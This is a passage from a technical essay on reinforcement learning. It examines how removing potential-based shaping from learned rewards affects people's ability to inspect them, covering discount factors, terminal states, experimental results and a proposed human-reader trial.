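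*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the equivalence compares agents that have seen the same samples. This objection is weak for Q-learning with a table, since two agents that choose actions in the same way will also collect the same kind of samples. The bigger problem is neural networks, for which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against assuming the equivalence. The initial guesses are therefore only a rough guide to what a large agent will do.

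### Even a constant can decide whether training works

Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same number to every potential can determine whether an agent learns anything. The change looks harmless, and some removal methods don't try to identify the number.

In one experiment, Q-learning agents trained on a gridworld with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a potential that measured the distance to the goal and was a perfect guide to the task. The Q-values started at −1, 0 or 1, and each starting value was tested with several constant shifts. For each starting value, only the shift that matched it led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When the Q-values started at 1, for example, the matching shift added just 0.05 to the reward of every step that didn't end the episode.

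Müller and Kudenko also tested mountain car, the task in which Jenner and Gleave's search recovered some rewards exactly except for a constant. The agent used a neural network and received a reward of −1 on every step until it reached the top. Of the shifts they tried, only 0 and 1 led to agents that solved the task reliably, and the agents with a shift of 1 did best. These shifts don't change a smoothness cost, so the same cleaned curve could represent a reward that trains a good agent or one that trains a useless agent.

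### Navigation experiments with different potentials

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured the effect of the potential with everything else held fixed. Their agent had to cross a 9×9 grid through a single gap, either in a wall or in a line of lava that ends the episode on contact. It saw only a nearby 7×7 or 5×5 area and had no memory. They trained it with PPO, a widely used algorithm for neural-network agents, for 3 million steps per run, with ten runs per condition and 160 in total. They registered the main comparisons in advance.

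The original reward was given only at the goal. Two of the shaped versions used the negative distance to the goal as the potential, one with distance measured in a straight line and the other along the shortest path around obstacles. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, where 1 is perfect.

| Obstacle and view | Original reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
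|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

A perfect canonicalization would give all three rewards the same heatmap, even though the shortest-path potential helped agents a great deal with the lava. Agents trained on the original reward mostly failed there because they couldn't find the gap. The evidence that the shortest-path potential worked better than the original reward is borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

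In the last row, the same potential seems to have hurt performance. Three of its ten runs never learned the task, while the other seven ended with success rates of at least 94%. Because the runs split this way, the difference from the original reward is not statistically significant, although the smaller loss from the straight-line potential is significant.

The three failed agents moved in loops until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of discounting. A negative potential adds a small bonus to every step, even when the agent stands still, and these bonuses add up over a long episode. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time did collect more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). But when they shifted the potential so that standing still gave a small penalty, two of ten runs still never learned, and they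 don't know the cause.

The researchers tested two small tasks with one set of training settings, and they wrote the potentials by hand. A potential that a reward network learns by accident need not resemble a distance to the goal, so it could well do more harm than the handwritten ones.

A good reply to all this is that a plot of a reward is meant to show the goal, which is the same with or without the shaping. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, also by Müller and Kudenko, includes an encouraging test in which a simulated robot arm learned to open a door. The potential came from comparisons of images, and in one condition every comparison was labelled the wrong way round. Over 20 runs, the agents were slow at first but still learned to earn the true reward. However, the researchers had limited the potential to values between 0 and 0.9, below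 the reward of 1 for success, while a potential hidden in a learned reward has no such limit.

Jenner and Gleave acknowledge the problem and expect it to matter most where training is difficult. An inspector can reduce it by plotting the removed potential beside the cleaned reward. Wiewiora's result implies that this second heatmap shows roughly where the agent's initial guesses are too high or too low. In the corridor, it would show −10 at the goal, which is a clear warning. A developer could instead train the agent on the cleaned reward that people inspected, but a sparse reward is often hard to learn from, as the lava runs show.

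### Removing shaping with the wrong discount factor

Removal methods need a discount factor. If a reward contains shaping at γ and someone subtracts the same potential using another value g, the remainder is

(γ − g)Φ(s′)

The agent then appears to receive a bonus or penalty just for arriving in a state. The next table shows the corridor with γ = 0.9. The last column starts from another shaped reward, whose potential (0, 5, 10) rises towards the goal.

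| Transition | Shaped reward | Removed with 0.9 | Removed with 1 | Rising potential, removed with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1→2 | −4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2→1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2→2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2→3 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3→3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With the misleading potential, the mistake leaves an extra 0.5 for arriving in state 2 and an extra 1 for arriving in state 3, which happens to make the goal look better than it is. With the rising potential, the mistake makes staying in state 3 lose 1 per step, or 10 in total, so the best plan is to go back to state 1 and stay there. A reader would conclude that the network had learned to avoid the goal, although the learned reward was equivalent to the true one. A search that used the wrong discount factor would choose a different potential, but its output would generally not be equivalent to the input either.

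The right discount factor for removing shaping is the one the agent will be trained with, which may differ from the one implicit in the data. If judges compare whole attempts without discounting later rewards, their judgements can't rule out terms of the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), provided that Φ is the same at every start and the same at every end. To an agent with γ = 0.99, such a term is potential shaping plus an extra 0.01Φ(s′). If the potential is 50 throughout some room, the extra term gives the agent a real incentive to stay there: 0.5 per step, or a discounted total of 50 if it never leaves. Removing shaping with a factor of 1 would give a cleaner plot but hide this incentive, while using 0.99 would leave it visible.

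### Where the episode ends

Shaping changes the return of an episode with T steps by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term disappears in an endless task, as Jenner and colleagues note, but it remains when the episode ends. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that the agent's actions influence which state comes last and so affect this term. Terminal states therefore need a potential of 0.

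The corridor's shaped rewards break this rule if the episode ends in state 3, where the potential is −10. Going right from state 2 then earns a total of −3, while staying in state 2 forever earns 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 5. An optimal agent therefore never goes to the goal.

A removal method that treated state 3 as an ordinary state would subtract the whole potential and return the original reward, with its single bright transition. The reader would then approve a reward that trains the agent to avoid state 3. If the method holds the potential of state 3 at 0, it can remove only the shaping from state 2. The cleaned reward is then −8 for entering state 3 and 0 everywhere else, which describes the task correctly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that a learned potential won't be 0 at terminal states unless the code sets it to 0.

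Researchers disagree about what the potential should be when a time limit cuts an episode short. Müller and Kudenko set it to 0 at the cut-off too. In some of their gridworld runs, this created a false goal. The shift had made the potentials large and negative, so the cut-off came with a large positive reward, and some agents kept returning to the ordinary square where an earlier episode had stopped. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential at the cut-off, which, with their limit of 324 steps, can change the discounted return by at most 4% of the largest potential. The plotting code should treat the cut-off the same way the training code does. The potential must be 0 if the training algorithm treats the cut-off as the end, but the state is not really terminal if the algorithm estimates what the agent would have earned afterward.

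Even correct shaping can make a bad ending look attractive. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes an agent that has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. Breaking one ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of −0.9 before the agent gets the coffee and −1 afterwards, it earns 0.09 or 0.1 for a step that changes nothing, but 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration. This happens because γΦ(s′) cancels most of −Φ(s) on an ordinary step but none of it on the last step.

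If a removal method leaves some of the potential behind, the remainder will be largest at the ends of episodes, where an inspector is likely to look first. Large shaping rewards at these points can also affect the agent. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, a step into the lava halfway to the goal earned about 0.5 from the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. During the first 500,000 training steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava under the shaped reward, compared with 23% under the original. Dying was never the best policy under either reward, but an agent early in training hasn't yet learned the best policy.

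### A wider class of changes removes more clutter but depends on the environment

In a fixed environment, S′-redistribution leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, just as potential shaping does. A plot of individual transitions still shows all of this redistribution after the shaping is removed.

A reward for the random environments that Skalse and colleagues used, with 32 states and 4 actions, has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries. Potential shaping accounts for 32 degrees of freedom, one for each state, and redistribution for 3,968. The remaining 96 determine the reward's overall scale and how it ranks policies. Many of the entries are for impossible transitions, which can be left out of a plot. But where an action has several possible outcomes, removing only potential shaping may still leave most of the irrelevant variation. This problem doesn't arise in deterministic environments, where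 each action has only one possible outcome.

VAL removes both kinds of change, but only for the dynamics used to compute it. In the earlier example, where going right from state 2 succeeds half the time, VAL gives the same result for a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure as for a reward of −9 for success and 10 for failure. If the success rate rises to 60%, their expected values become 0.6 and −1.4. A small improvement in the robot's wheels would therefore reverse what the second reward encourages.

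Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful limitation. An inspector who cares about a new environment can compute VAL with its dynamics, which only requires samples from that environment. This is a fair answer when people know where the agent will act, but it doesn't help much when they want to reuse a reward in environments they can't yet simulate.

Jenner and Gleave suggest a compromise. People often know some facts about the dynamics that hold in every environment, and these may justify removing a class of transformations larger than potential shaping but smaller than everything that is harmless in one environment. Neither their paper nor the STARC paper contains such a class for a practical case. A simpler option is to make two plots, one with only the shaping removed and one averaged over outcomes. If an action's outcomes have very different rewards in the first plot but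 an unremarkable average in the second, the reward is sensitive to the outcome probabilities, and the inspector should ask how well anyone knows them.

### A wrong reward stays wrong

An equivalent reward has the same optimal policies as the learned one, even when those policies are bad. Inspectors want this, because a method that hid errors from the plot would still leave them in the agent. But some errors don't show up in the reward values.

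Michaud and colleagues found an example in Seaquest, an Atari game. They trained a network to predict the game's reward from the screen, which included the score. Occlusion maps, made by blurring parts of the image to see which affect the output, showed that the network relied mostly on the score display. In Seaquest the display changes at the same moment the player earns a point, so a network can predict the reward without detecting anything else in the game. In Breakout the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the position of the ball instead.

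When the researchers hid the score, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became far noisier. Preprocessing could not have predicted this from ordinary recordings. If two networks give the same rewards on every sampled transition, a method that uses only those rewards produces the same plot for both, even if one network detects hits and the other detects changes in the score.

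Despite the accidental cue, the noisy reward learned for Seaquest was still good enough to train new agents. These agents scored 712 with the display and 540 without it, while agents trained on the true reward scored 1,746 and 934. The change in the learned reward's outputs therefore made the cue look more harmful than it was.

Preprocessing may help with that second problem. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the flawed rule in their gridworld network by editing screens by hand. On screens with many goal blocks, for example, the network gave a large negative reward even when the agent had just reached a goal. But as with the two-goal grid, they couldn't tell from the raw numbers which errors would change behaviour. Shaping with a constant potential would have raised all the rewards by the same amount, so that the goals stood out against values near 0.

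Jenner and Gleave describe preprocessing as a first step before other ways of examining the network. The inspector should include edited or unusual situations in the sample and recompute the potential with them, because a potential network fitted only to normal screens may give arbitrary values on edited ones. The preprocessed reward would still be equivalent to the learned reward, but it could be as cluttered as before.

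Michaud and colleagues caution that their own methods could create "a false sense of security", because the methods can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to. A heatmap with the shaping removed has the same limitation, and its tidiness may make people less inclined to keep looking for problems.

### Do people find more faults?

The case for preprocessing assumes that people judge a reward better afterwards, but no published trial seems to have tested this. Jenner and Gleave relied on their own reading of the plots. Skalse et al. and Nyanhongo et al. compared distances between rewards, without human readers.

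A useful trial would show people a task description and a plot of a reward, then ask whether an agent should be trained on that reward. Half of the rewards would contain a known fault, such as a false goal, a missing penalty or a terminal state whose reward has the wrong sign. Some people would see the raw reward and others a preprocessed equivalent. A third group could watch recordings of a trained agent, as developers usually do now.

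The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as faults found. Raw plots look wrong so often that a suspicious reader could reject nearly all of them and catch nearly every fault. Suppose that readers of raw plots reject 90% of the faulty rewards and 80% of the sound ones, while readers of cleaned plots reject 70% of the faulty rewards and 20% of the sound ones. The first group finds more faults, but its verdicts are much less informative about which rewards are faulty. The researchers could also ask readers to mark the fault and predict what the agent will do, which would help show whether readers understood the reward or were only suspicious of the plot.

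Such a trial is feasible. The researchers would need about 170 independent judgements of faulty rewards in each group to detect an improvement from 50% to 65% of faults found, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting it. Twenty readers judging ten faulty rewards each would supply 200, but judgements by the same person are not fully independent, so the researchers should recruit more.

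In a trial comparing readers of raw and cleaned reward plots, the choice of rewards matters more than the number of readers. If the researchers add shaping to simple rewards, as in Jenner and Gleave's first tests, preprocessing will almost certainly help readers, because it restores a plot that anyone can read. Learned rewards would be a fairer test, since they stay noisy after the shaping is gone. The trial should also include rewards whose cleaned plots look fine but which train bad agents, such as the corridor reward that a greedy agent can't learn from. If readers of cleaned plots approved more of these rewards, and with more confidence, than readers of raw plots did, preprocessing would have made the inspection worse.
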